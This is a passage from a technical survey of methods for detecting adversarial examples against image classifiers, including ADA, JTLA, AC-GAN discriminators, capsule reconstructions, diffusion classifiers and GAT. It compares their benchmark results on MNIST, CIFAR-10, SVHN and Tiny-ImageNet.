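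Weak attacks were harder to detect. With the least weight on changing the label, the CW attack lowered the AUC to 0.711, although only 31% of these attacks succeeded. Both figures tended to rise as the attack grew stronger, so results at one setting are a poor guide to results at others.

Some of the false alarms came from clean images that the classifier had misclassified. In one test on CIFAR-10, the final version flagged 8.5% of all clean images but 15.9% of the misclassified ones. Excluding misclassified images from another test raised the AUC of the simpler multi-layer version from 0.876 to 0.916, about a third of the way to a perfect score. Flagging these images may be useful, since it stops the system from acting on a wrong label.

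### A later test of ADA

Wang and colleagues, including two of ADA's three designers, tested ADA again with larger networks and another dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. They found that the usual criterion for choosing the number of mixture components could give far too few for high-dimensional layers. To avoid this, they trained an autoencoder to compress each layer's features and fitted the mixtures to the compressed features.

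The table gives pAUC-0.2, for which a perfect score is 0.2. The CW examples are the high-confidence kind.

| Data and attack | Kernel density | Mahalanobis | ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CW | 0.189 | 0.186 | 0.172 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.182 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0.053 | 0.104 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.164 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, CW | 0.054 | 0.092 | 0.131 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM | 0.117 | 0.110 | 0.139 |

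Against CW on CIFAR-10, ADA detected about 80% of adversarial examples on average over the permitted range of false positives, compared with 52% for the Mahalanobis distance and 27% for the kernel density. On MNIST, both of the simpler detectors did better than ADA. The simpler detectors used only the penultimate layer while ADA used several, so the results do not show how much of ADA's advantage on the harder datasets came from comparing classes.

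Performance was lower on Tiny-ImageNet, where the classifier correctly classified only 61% of clean test images. With 200 classes, a clean image is also more likely to fit some other class well, such as a similar kind of animal. An attack that changes the label from one such class to the other is harder to distinguish from an ordinary mistake.

### JTLA: counting the classes of neighbours

Fitting a density to a layer with thousands of features is difficult. Raghuram and colleagues avoid this in JTLA (joint statistical testing across deep neural network layers for anomalies), a detector that uses the classes of the clean examples nearest to the new input.

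JTLA needs a reference set of labelled clean images that the classifier did not see in training. At each layer, it finds the new input's $k$ nearest neighbours in this set and counts how many belong to each class. The designers set $k$ to $n^{0.4}$, rounded up, where $n$ is the number of reference images. With 8,000 images, this gives 37 neighbours.

The detector then asks whether these counts are normal for the assigned class. For clean images that the classifier labels "dog", let $\pi_i$ be the average share of neighbours from class $i$. With $k_i$ neighbours from class $i$, the statistic is

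$$T=\sum_i k_i\log\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}.$$

This is the log-likelihood ratio for a multinomial distribution, which describes counts in several categories. It is zero when the counts match the expected shares exactly and grows as the difference between them increases. JTLA computes it once for the assigned class and once for each possible true class.

Take an altered cat with 20 neighbours, and for simplicity treat all classes other than "dog" and "cat" as one.

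| | Dogs | Cats | Others | Statistic $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of the altered cat | 3 | 16 | 1 | |
| Expected for images labelled "dog" | 14 | 4 | 2 | 16.9 |
| Expected for true cats | 4 | 14 | 2 | 0.6 |

The neighbours are very unusual for an image labelled "dog" but normal for one labelled "cat". The statistic $T$ also grows when the neighbours fit the class unusually well. An image whose 20 neighbours are all dogs would have a $T$ of 7.1 against the expected counts for "dog". JTLA compares this value with those of clean images to tell whether it is unusual.

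Counting neighbours, like ADA's ratio, can miss an input that lies far from all the clean data. Such an input still has $k$ nearest neighbours, and if most of them are dogs, the counts look normal for an input labelled "dog". The version of JTLA for unfamiliar images checks only the assigned class. It did better than two other detectors that learned from clean data alone, but worse than the Mahalanobis detector, which was trained on examples of unfamiliar images.

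### Turning each layer's statistic into a p-value

The typical size of $T$ varies by layer. In an early layer, an image of a dog may have neighbours from many classes, while in a late layer nearly all its neighbours may be dogs. JTLA therefore uses clean images of the same class to convert each statistic to a p-value, which puts all layers on one scale.

The number of reference images limits how small a p-value can be. With 800 in a class, the smallest nonzero p-value is 0.00125. A p-value of zero has no logarithm, so a builder needs a rule to prevent zeros, such as PixelDefend's, which adds 1 to both the count and the total.

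Fisher's method combines p-values by adding their logarithms:

$$\log q=\sum_{\ell}\log p_\ell,$$

where $p_\ell$ is the p-value at layer $\ell$. If the $L$ layers were independent, $-2\log q$ would follow a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom for clean inputs, which would give an exact combined p-value. But each layer computes its features from those of earlier layers, so an image that is unusual in one is often unusual in the next. If eight layers all have a p-value of 0.2, Fisher's method gives a combined value of 0.058. If the layers merely repeated the same evidence, the right answer would still be 0.2.

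JTLA can avoid this error in its false positive rate by setting the threshold on the final scores of clean images. The method may still give too much weight to evidence that several layers share. Raghuram and colleagues also tried the harmonic mean, which suits tests that depend on one another:

$$q=\frac{L}{\sum_\ell 1/p_\ell}.$$

They omit the constant $L$ because it does not affect the final comparison. The two methods respond to different patterns of evidence:

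| P-values at eight layers | Fisher's method | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.2 | 0.058 | 0.2 |
| One of 0.001, seven of 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.008 |

Fisher's method gives a lower combined p-value than the harmonic mean when every layer is slightly unusual, and a higher one when only one layer is very unusual. ADA takes the maximum over layers, so it is closer to the harmonic mean in this respect.

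A third option is to treat the statistics from all layers as one point and measure how isolated that point is among the points from clean images. This accounts for dependence between layers, but it needs many clean images in each class to work well.

### The final score and honest mistakes

Let $q_a$ be the combined value for the assigned class and $q_c$ the one for another class $c$. JTLA scores the input by

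$$S=\log\frac{\max_{c\ne a}q_c}{q_a}.$$

If the best other class has a value of 0.4 and the assigned class has 0.001, the score is $\log 400$, or 6.0, so the input looks like an attack. If the values are 0.01 and 0.5, the score is $\log 0.02$, or −3.9, as we would expect for a clean image with the correct label.

A clean cat that the classifier mistakes for a dog should score between these, because the reference images for the label "dog" include similar mistakes. Its value might be 0.4 for "cat" and 0.05, instead of 0.001, for "dog". The score would then be $\log 8$, or about 2.1. A threshold of 4 would accept this image and reject the attack, but it would also accept an attack that fits the assigned class as well as this image does.

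An altered image can receive a medium score because its layers disagree. Suppose that in an early layer the altered cat has p-values of 0.4 for "cat" and 0.001 for "dog", and in a late layer it has 0.01 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog". Fisher's method adds the evidence from both layers:

$$\log\frac{0.4}{0.001}+\log\frac{0.01}{0.5}=6.0-3.9=2.1.$$

The late layer cancels most of the evidence from the early one, so the attack gets the same score as the ordinary misclassification. Taking the maximum across layers, as ADA does, would keep the early layer's high score, but it would also keep any false alarm from a single layer.

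### Two related tests

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds Are Odd*, also compare the assigned class with every other class, but they use only the classifier's output. Their test adds random noise to the input and measures how the gap between the raw outputs for the two classes changes on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[(Z_c-Z_a)(x+\eta)\big]-(Z_c-Z_a)(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the noise. If noise tends to move an image labelled "dog" strongly back towards "cat", the label is suspect. Some pairs of classes have naturally unstable gaps, so the test subtracts the average change for clean images and divides by its standard deviation.

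Deep k-nearest neighbours, from a 2018 paper of that name by Papernot and McDaniel, came before JTLA and also finds neighbours in several layers. For the assigned class, it counts the neighbours from all other classes and converts the count to a p-value. Raghuram and colleagues describe this as a special case of their statistic with only two categories. In the example above, it would count 17 neighbours that are not dogs, without using the information that 16 of them are cats.

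### JTLA against five other detectors

Raghuram and colleagues compared JTLA with both of these tests and three other detectors. The first was the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues. The second, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), ignores class and measures how the input's neighbours are spread around it. The third, the trust score, uses distances to the dense regions of each class. The Mahalanobis and LID detectors were trained with labelled attacks, while the others used only clean data.

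The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Raghuram and colleagues report that JTLA did best in almost every test on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The Mahalanobis detector, Roth's test and deep k-nearest neighbours each did well in some tests and badly in others, and LID did poorly in nearly all. On MNIST, Roth's test was the best of the six against PGD, and both Roth's test and the trust score equalled or slightly beat JTLA against CW and FGSM.

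The ranking changed again when the attacks varied in strength and the supervised detectors were tested on a different attack from the one they had trained on. Roth's test came first and JTLA second against CW on CIFAR-10. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that Roth's test suits CW because the attack works directly on the gap between two class outputs.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, Roth's test had a pAUC-0.2 of only 0.091 against high-confidence CW examples and 0.057 against low-confidence ones. The two groups attacked different networks with different settings, and neither paper explains the conflict. Roth's test is also slow because it has to run the classifier on many noisy copies of each input. Each part of the CIFAR-10 experiment took 143 minutes with Roth's test and under 3 minutes with JTLA.

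Neither group tested ADA against JTLA. Their results come from different classifiers, attacks and measures, so they do not show which method is better.

### What each part of JTLA contributes

Raghuram and colleagues also changed JTLA one part at a time. They tested PGD with changes of at most 1/255 and CW with the lowest confidence setting. The table gives average precision, which summarises, across detection thresholds, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. This score depends on how many attacks the test contains, so figures in different columns can't be compared. The full version uses Fisher's method and also includes p-values for pairs of layers.

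| Version | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, CW | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.738 | 0.963 | 0.771 | 0.966 |
| No pairs of layers | 0.739 | 0.963 | 0.773 | 0.967 |
| Harmonic mean instead of Fisher | 0.730 | 0.961 | 0.761 | 0.965 |
| All layers treated as one point | 0.716 | 0.956 | 0.744 | 0.965 |
| Assigned class only | 0.708 | 0.952 | 0.749 | 0.962 |
| Last layer only | 0.635 | 0.914 | 0.740 | 0.966 |

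Checking other classes improved every result, by between 0.004 and 0.030. In the ADA experiments, the comparison also usually helped a little, and it helped a lot only when the clean images were unexpectedly noisy. Most of JTLA's performance therefore comes from testing the assigned class.

Fisher's method did slightly better than the alternatives even though it wrongly assumes that layers are independent, possibly because attacks leave weak evidence in many layers and Fisher's method adds it up. Raghuram and colleagues think that treating all the layers as one point did worse because there were too few clean images in each class. Including pairs of layers didn't help here, so it is reasonable to leave them out.

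### Which layers hold the evidence

On SVHN, dropping all but the last layer cut average precision against PGD from 0.738 to 0.635. Using the last three layers gave 0.685, so earlier layers held useful evidence. Against CW on CIFAR-10, the last layer alone did as well as all eight. CW works directly on that layer's outputs, which may be why its effects are clear there.

These tests removed early layers but never late ones, so they do not show whether the late layers sometimes cancel good evidence, as in the example above. A builder could check by removing each layer in turn and measuring detection on several attacks.

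ADA takes its score from the single layer with the largest disagreement. On CIFAR-10, averaged over three attacks, the first max-pooling layer supplied the score for 37% of detections, the second for 40% and the penultimate layer for 23%. A detector that used only the penultimate layer would therefore have missed the strongest evidence in more than three-quarters of these cases, though it might still have caught many of them with weaker evidence.

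Wang and colleagues plotted images of clean cats, clean dogs, and cats that an attack had altered so that the classifier labelled them "dog". At each of three depths, they trained a separate network on the features to recognise real data and tell the classes apart, then plotted that network's internal features in two dimensions. With pixels as input, the altered cats were well separated from the clean dogs. They lay among the clean cats at the first convolutional layer, and between the clean cats and the clean dogs at the eleventh.

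In a direct plot of the classifier's penultimate-layer features, some altered images were very close to clean images of dogs. The plot shows only two dimensions, so a detector might still be able to separate images that overlap in it. But the movement from one class to the other agrees with the layer-by-layer measurements described earlier.

Early layers are harder to use, even though the attack has moved the image less there. They have many features, which do not yet separate the classes in a simple way, so Gaussian mixtures and kernel densities describe them badly. JTLA first projects the features onto fewer dimensions, using a method designed to keep neighbours together. For the first convolutional layer of its CIFAR-10 network, this reduced 65,536 values to 330.

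Wang and colleagues used a class-conditional generative model, so the designer does not have to choose a type of density. On high-confidence CW examples from CIFAR-10, their detector had a pAUC-0.2 of 0.181 when it modelled the first convolutional layer and 0.188 when it modelled the pixels. They did not publish scores for this detector at later layers, so their evidence that detection gets harder with depth comes mainly from the plots.

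## Modelling the input itself, given its class

If an attacker can change each pixel only slightly, an altered photograph of a cat stays close to the original. This limit doesn't apply to the classifier's features, which in late layers may end up among those of real dogs. If a class-conditional model of the pixels can tell cats from dogs, it can therefore provide stronger evidence against the label "dog" than a model of the features can.

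Pixels have the disadvantage of being much harder to model. Kernel densities and Gaussian mixtures describe them badly, as they do early layers, so detectors that work on pixels rely on deep generative models.

### Two tests with one model of the pixels

Li and colleagues ran both of their tests on the same generative model. The marginal test uses $-\log p(x)$, and the logit test uses $-\log p(x,a)$, where $a$ is the assigned class.

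They illustrate the difference with 2,000 training points scattered around two overlapping rings, one for each class. They set the thresholds so that each test rejects 10% of the training points, then assign every new point to the first class by hand. The marginal test accepts points near either ring, while the logit test accepts only those near the first class's ring. Both tests accept points where the rings cross, because these fit both classes.

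For images, Li and colleagues used variational autoencoders that take the class as well as the image. For each class $c$, an encoder $q$ proposes $K=10$ codes $z_1,\dots,z_K$ that might explain the image, and the model estimates

$$\log p(x,c)\approx\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(x,z_k,c)}{q(z_k|x,c)}.$$

Adding $p(x,c)$ over all classes gives $p(x)$. The model also acts as the classifier, assigning the class with the highest $p(x,c)$.

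These models were too inaccurate on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, so Li and colleagues used only its images of airplanes and frogs, which the models classified with about 90% accuracy. They attacked four versions of the model without taking the detector into account. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that were detected, as a range over the four versions. The false positive rate was 5%, so an uninformative score would also detect 5% of attacks. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

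| Attack | Marginal test | Logit test |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, changes of 0.05 | 6–16 | 7–19 |
| FGSM, changes of 0.1 | 17–39 | 17–42 |
| FGSM, changes of 0.2 | 99–100 | 99–100 |
| PGD, changes of 0.1 | 8–14 | 8–17 |
| PGD, changes of 0.2 | 33–43 | 33–44 |
| CW, moderate weight on changing the label | 3–8 | 3–9 |

Both tests fail against every attack except the strongest FGSM attack. PGD with changes of 0.1, which are large enough to see, fooled three of the four versions on about three-quarters of the images, and neither test caught more than 17% of the successful attacks on any version.

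The two tests perform almost equally because the same model assigns the label and checks it. The earlier bound for generative classifiers implies that, with two classes, their scores differ by at most 0.7 nats, apart from a constant. In the picture of the rings, the logit test had an advantage only because someone had labelled the points by hand, whereas the model would rarely assign a point on one ring to the other.

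The logit test did better on MNIST, where it detected 90–98% of successful FGSM attacks with changes of 0.2, compared with 80–93% for the marginal test. The scores can differ by up to 2.3 nats here, but the thresholds may matter more. The logit test has a separate threshold for each class. A single threshold would be too loose for some digits and too strict for others, because a thin "1" is easier to predict than an "8". A defender can get the same benefit with any score by setting a separate threshold for each assigned class.

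Li and colleagues attribute the poor results on airplanes and frogs partly to the model's use of squared error at each pixel. They therefore also fitted the same kind of model to features from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy stayed at about 90% on all ten classes, and the logit test worked much better than it had on pixels. Features from the ninth convolutional layer made the generative classifiers much more robust than features from a later, fully connected layer did.

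### How little of an image's likelihood depends on its class

The failure on pixels has a more general cause, which better autoencoders may not remove. As noted earlier, knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to adds at most 2.3 nats, on average, to a log-likelihood in the thousands. A wrong label can lower the log-likelihood by far more than that, and a detector that uses $p(x|a)$ alone works only if it does. In the earlier example with 3,072 numbers, the log-density of clean inputs had a standard deviation of 39 nats. At a false positive rate of 5%, the threshold lies 1.64 standard deviations, or 64 nats, below the average, so a wrong label must lower the log-density by 64 nats for the detector to catch half of the attacks. With two equally common classes, the model would have to give the wrong class a probability of about $10^{-28}$. Fetaya and colleagues make the same objection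 to real models, arguing that a wrong label looks like an outlier only if the model is far more confident than its accuracy justifies.

They also tested the space between classes by blending pairs of correctly classified images from different classes in varying proportions. If each class occupied its own region of high density, the blends should have had low likelihoods. This was true for MNIST, where every blend passed the detection threshold in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. For CIFAR-10, every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed, although the same threshold rejected about a fifth of real test images. The CIFAR-10 blends even had slightly higher likelihoods than the real images on average. This is probably partly because averaging two photographs smooths out detail, and these models tend to give smooth images high likelihood.

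An attacker can exploit this with the boundary attack, which starts from an image that the classifier already assigns to another class and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The attack needs no gradients. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 33/255 in $L_2$ distance, it fooled the classifier every time, and 67% to 72% of attempts also escaped detection, even though the attack did not use the detector. The same detector caught essentially all the CW examples, so testing it only on CW would have made it look nearly perfect.

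CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST because its classes are harder to tell apart and its images vary more for reasons unrelated to class. To separate these causes, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified the digits with 98% accuracy, but it needed 4.58 bits per value, compared with 1.10 for plain MNIST, and blends of two images again had higher likelihoods than real ones. Variation unrelated to class was therefore enough on its own to cause the failure. They repeated the analysis with PixelCNN++, a relative of the model in PixelDefend, and saw similar behaviour.

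### The AC-GAN detector

Wang and colleagues avoid computing a likelihood. Their detector uses an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), in which the generator $G(z|c)$ receives a class $c$ along with the random code $z$. The discriminator has two outputs. $D(x)$ is the probability that an image is real and not generated, and $p_D(c|x)$ is the probability that it belongs to class $c$. Training uses two quantities:

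$$L_{\text{source}}=\mathbb E_x\log D(x)+\mathbb E_{z,c}\log\big(1-D(G(z|c))\big),$$

$$L_{\text{class}}=\mathbb E_{x,y}\log p_D(y|x)+\mathbb E_{z,c}\log p_D\big(c\,|\,G(z|c)\big),$$

where $y$ is the true class of a real image. The discriminator learns to maximise their sum, so that it tells real images from generated ones and classifies both. The generator learns to minimise $L_{\text{source}}-L_{\text{class}}$, so that its images look real and clearly belong to the requested class.

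After training on clean images, the detector takes a new image $x$ and its assigned class $a$ and computes three statistics:

- $S_R=D(x)$, which should be low if the image does not look real
- $S_C=p_D(a|x)$, which should be low if the discriminator rejects the label
- $S_g=\min_z\|x-G(z|a)\|^2$, the smallest squared error with which the generator can reproduce the image as a member of class $a$

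Wang and colleagues tried three ways of using them. The discriminator version adds two logarithms,

$$S_d=\log D(x)+\log p_D(a|x),$$

and rejects the image if the total is too low. The generator version uses only $S_g$. The combined version fits a three-dimensional Gaussian to the statistics of clean images and computes a p-value from it.

The discriminator score has the same form as $\log p(x,a)=\log p(x)+\log p(a|x)$, but with $D(x)$ in place of the density $p(x)$. Suppose a clean photograph of a dog has $D(x)=0.7$ and $p_D(\text{dog}|x)=0.95$, which gives a score of −0.4. An altered cat that the classifier labels "dog" might have $D(x)=0.6$ and $p_D(\text{dog}|x)=0.01$, which gives −5.1. Almost all of the difference comes from the label term. In a likelihood model, ordinary differences between images could change $\log p(x)$ by much more than this and hide the label's effect. An image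 of nothing familiar, with $D(x)=0.01$ and $p_D(\text{dog}|x)=0.95$, would score −4.7, so the detector could reject it as well.

$D(x)$ is a less reliable measure of strangeness than a density would be, though. If the generator's images have density $p_g(x)$, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

With a perfect generator, the discriminator outputs 0.5 wherever there are real images, regardless of how common they are. An image unlike both the real and the generated ones is outside the discriminator's training data, so the discriminator could output anything for it.

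### Results against CW and FGSM

Wang and colleagues compared their detector with six others, using attacks that were not designed to evade any detector. The six were kernel density, the Mahalanobis distance, ADA, Roth's noise test, SID and f-AnoGAN, which scores reconstructions from a GAN that ignores class. Only SID trains on labelled attacks, and for each test they trained it on a different attack. They say their version of the Mahalanobis detector uses the assigned class, whereas the published version uses the nearest class.

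The table gives pAUC-0.2 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where 0.2 is perfect and 0.02 is chance. "High" and "low" are the two confidence levels of the CW attack.

| Detector | MNIST, CW high | MNIST, CW low | MNIST, FGSM | CIFAR-10, CW high | CIFAR-10, CW low | CIFAR-10, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Kernel density | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.188 | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.164 |
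| Mahalanobis | 0.186 | 0.183 | 0.190 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.178 |
| Roth's noise test | 0.062 | 0.041 | 0.054 | 0.091 | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| SID | 0.158 | 0.163 | 0.173 | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| ADA | 0.172 | 0.173 | 0.182 | 0.159 | 0.160 | 0.178 |
| AC-GAN, generator | 0.153 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| AC-GAN, discriminator | 0.192 | 0.197 | 0.186 | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.182 |
| AC-GAN, combined | 0.192 | 0.196 | 0.191 | 0.180 | 0.183 | 0.162 |
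| AC-GAN, discriminator on first-layer features | 0.190 | 0.187 | 0.182 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.177 |

On CIFAR-10, the discriminator version detected an average of 94% of high-confidence CW attacks over false positive rates up to 20%, compared with 80% for ADA and 29% for f-AnoGAN. Its advantage was much smaller against FGSM, where ADA and the Mahalanobis distance came close.

On Tiny-ImageNet, Wang and colleagues tested only the discriminator version and four of the other detectors.

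| Detector | CW high | CW low | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| Kernel density | 0.054 | 0.057 | 0.117 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.092 | 0.086 | 0.110 |
| ADA | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.139 |
| AC-GAN, discriminator | 0.153 | 0.159 | 0.150 |

The order is nearly the same, but the AC-GAN discriminator's average detection rate against high-confidence CW falls to 77%. Training was also harder. Wang and colleagues say that an AC-GAN with many classes is prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces nearly the same image every time. Training took over 15 hours on this dataset, compared with under an hour and a half on CIFAR-10, though they say the classifier takes about as long to train.

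### Why conditioning alone is not enough

The generator and discriminator versions come from the same trained AC-GAN and both use the assigned class, but the generator version did no better than chance on CIFAR-10. The kernel density also uses the assigned class, but it did slightly worse against high-confidence CW than f-AnoGAN, which does not.

The generator fails on CIFAR-10 because its errors are as large for clean images as for attacked ones. A generator for dogs should reproduce a cat poorly, but this one also poorly reproduces the particular dog in a clean photograph. MNIST digits of one class vary much less, and on them the generator version reached average detection rates of about 75–80%. It was also slow, taking 12.9 seconds to find the best code for one CIFAR-10 image, while the discriminator needed 0.002 seconds.

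Defense-GAN, an existing defence that classifies a GAN's reconstruction of an image instead of the image itself, showed the same weakness in a related experiment. On high-confidence CW attacks that the AC-GAN detector had caught, it recovered the correct class for 92% of MNIST digits but only 21% of CIFAR-10 images. Replacing Defense-GAN with a network that receives the whole image, and so does not have to rebuild it from a random code, raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 85%.

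The benchmark does not measure how much the assigned class adds, because no two rows differ only in whether the score uses it. The AC-GAN discriminator and f-AnoGAN have different networks, training and scores. The AC-GAN discriminator and the kernel density differ in model type and in whether they use pixels or late features. The AC-GAN rows differ in their statistics and layers, but all depend on the assigned class.

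Other results suggest that detection depends largely on the label. The discriminator gave the correct class the highest probability for 83% of the high-confidence CW examples caught on CIFAR-10. In these cases the attack had fooled the classifier but not the discriminator, so $p_D(a|x)$ would have been low. The figure somewhat overstates how often the discriminator resists the attack, because it covers only caught examples, and the detector is more likely to catch an example when $p_D(a|x)$ is low.

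Anyone with a trained AC-GAN could easily test which term detects adversarial examples by scoring the same images with $\log D(x)$ alone, with $\log p_D(a|x)$ alone and with their sum. If $\log p_D(a|x)$ alone does as well as the sum, the detector is in effect a second classifier that checks the first. An ordinary network might then do the same job without a generator, unless attacks transfer to it more easily than to the discriminator.

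### Rebuilding the image from the assigned class

Capsule networks provide a closer comparison. A capsule is a group of units that represents one thing in an image and how it appears, such as its slant or thickness. The last layer has one capsule for each class, and the network assigns the class whose capsule is most active. A second network then tries to rebuild the image from that capsule alone, with the values from all the others set to zero.

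*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) uses the distance between the input image and this reconstruction as an anomaly score. If an attack makes a "4" activate the capsule for "9", the second network produces a "9", which differs from the input image. Unlike the version that uses the AC-GAN's generator, this detector doesn't have to search for the best code, because the classifier has already computed one.

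Qin, Frosst and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary convolutional networks in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019). They divided the penultimate layer into one group of units per class and used the sum of each group as the raw output for that class. One version rebuilds the image from the assigned class's group, and the other from all the groups. Both have the same architecture and number of parameters, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of conditioning.

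The table gives the percentage of successful targeted attacks that each detector caught, calculated from Qin and colleagues' results. The attackers did not take the detector into account, and the threshold rejected 5% of clean validation images. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Data and attack | Capsule network | Convolutional, assigned class only | Convolutional, all classes |
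|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, CW | 98 | 91 | 53 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 82 | 69 | 81 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CW | 74 | 57 | 18 |
| SVHN, PGD | 45 | 9 | 14 |
| SVHN, CW | 10 | 6 | 6 |

For the convolutional networks, conditioning on the class greatly improved detection of CW on the two greyscale datasets. It somewhat worsened detection of PGD on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, but improved it on both datasets when the attacks were untargeted. On SVHN, neither convolutional version detected CW much more often than it rejected clean images.

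Even this comparison leaves some doubt about the cause. With ten classes, the conditional version rebuilds the image from a tenth as many units, and a smaller code might by itself make unusual images harder to reproduce. A control for this could rebuild the image from an equally small code that does not depend on the class. Qin and colleagues also trained the two networks separately, so the attacks targeted different classifiers.

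The detectors also flagged many errors that were not caused by an attack. Qin and colleagues altered MNIST digits in ways that usually leave them recognisable to people, such as blurring them or lowering the contrast. With altered contrast, the conditional convolutional network misclassified 72% of the digits and failed to flag 33%, while the unconditional one misclassified 73% and failed to flag 49%. The capsule network misclassified 92% but flagged every error. Rejecting the flagged images avoids acting on wrong labels, but it also discards images that a better classifier could have labelled correctly.

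Qin and colleagues attribute the poor results on SVHN to measuring the distance between images by their pixels, which is a poor guide to how similar colour photographs look. They also expect problems with complex scenes, because the network has to rebuild the whole picture, including the background and any other objects, from a description of one class. As with the AC-GAN's generator, errors on clean images can then be too large for the detector to pick out a wrong label. An attacker who knows of the detector can also search for changes that keep the reconstruction error low.

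### Searching every class for an explanation

A capsule detector classifies the image first and then tries to rebuild it. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) reverse this order and call the approach analysis by synthesis. Their model learns what the digits of each class look like. Given a new image, it searches within each class for the digit that best explains the image, then assigns the class with the best explanation.

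They attacked the model in many ways, including with an attack designed to exploit its structure. They reported the best robustness on MNIST at the time for changes measured by $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distance. Most of the successful attacks pushed the image towards the point where a person would also hesitate between the two digits. A detector should not be expected to treat such an image as clearly mislabelled.

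The method needs a lot of computation. According to Li and colleagues, it tries thousands of random codes and then takes tens of optimisation steps for every combination of image and class. Schott and colleagues showed results only for MNIST, where the class accounts for much of the variation between images. Fetaya and colleagues regard the method as proof that class-conditional generative models can be very robust in practice, but their own results with added backgrounds give reason to doubt that it would work as well on photographs.

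### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models describe photographs better than the earlier models did, and some of them can take the class as an input. To estimate how well an image fits class $c$, a diffusion classifier adds noise to it and measures how accurately the model can predict that noise when told the class:

$$\log p(x|c)\approx-\mathbb E_{t,\eta}\Big[w_t\,\|\eta-\hat\eta(x_t,t,c)\|^2\Big]+\text{constant}.$$

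Here $x_t$ is the image after adding noise $\eta$ at level $t$, $\hat\eta$ is the model's prediction of the noise, and $w_t$ weights the noise levels. The right-hand side approximates a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Repeating this for every class and applying Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class.

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) builds a classifier of this kind from one pretrained diffusion model, without training it on any attack. It starts by observing that an adversarial example does not make a diffusion model produce an image of a different class. It also argues that an optimal diffusion model would be completely robust under the usual limits on the size of the change. As with the nearly perfect models discussed earlier, a guarantee for the optimum does not necessarily hold for a trained model.

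*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024) proves bounds on how quickly such classifiers' outputs can change as the image changes. It then obtains much tighter bounds by classifying images with added noise. On CIFAR-10, the paper certifies over 80% of images against any change with an $L_2$ size below 0.25, and over 70% against any change below 0.5. For comparison, a change of 8/255 to every value, as in many of the experiments above, has an $L_2$ size of 1.7.

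Both papers aim to classify attacked images correctly, but a defender could use the same models for detection by rejecting any image on which the diffusion classifier disagrees with the original one. Suppose the certificate guarantees that the diffusion classifier labels a cat image correctly after any change below 0.5. If an attack within that limit makes the original classifier output "dog", the two classifiers will disagree, even if the attacker knows about the detector. The guarantee covers only the certified images, and every clean image on which the two classifiers disagree is a false alarm.

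Like other tests that compare classes, this one largely cancels out irrelevant variation but could accept an image that resembles no class. The computation grows with the number of classes because the model has to predict the noise separately for each class.

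## Training a detector to check the assigned class

A generative model has to learn many details of dog photographs, such as fur, poses and surroundings, before it can show that a photograph labelled "dog" is really of a cat, and much of this detail is irrelevant to the label. Results suggested that the AC-GAN's discriminator worked largely as a second classifier, and a designer can train a network for that job alone. The network estimates the probability that an input belongs to its assigned class, and the system rejects the input if this probability is too low.

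### One detector for each class

Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2019), in *GAT*, train a separate binary classifier for every class. GAT stands for generative adversarial training. The detector for class $k$ outputs $d_k(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is a clean member of that class. It learns from clean members of class $k$ and altered members of all the other classes, by minimising

$$\mathbb E_{x\notin k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}-\log\big(1-d_k(x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\mathbb E_{x\in k}\big[-\log d_k(x)\big].$$

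The maximum in the first term represents an attack on the detector. Given a photograph of a cat, the training procedure uses PGD to search for the change $\delta$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that makes the dog detector most confident that the photograph is a clean image of a dog. It then adjusts the detector to reject the altered photograph. The attacks change as the detector improves, whereas the detector in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* learned from attacks on a fixed classifier.

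Checking a new input takes three steps:

1. The classifier assigns a class $a$.
2. The system runs the detector for that class and ignores the others.
3. It rejects the input if $d_a(x)$ is below a threshold, which is 0.5 in the basic version.

If an attack makes the classifier label a cat "dog", the system therefore runs the dog detector, which trained on many altered cats.

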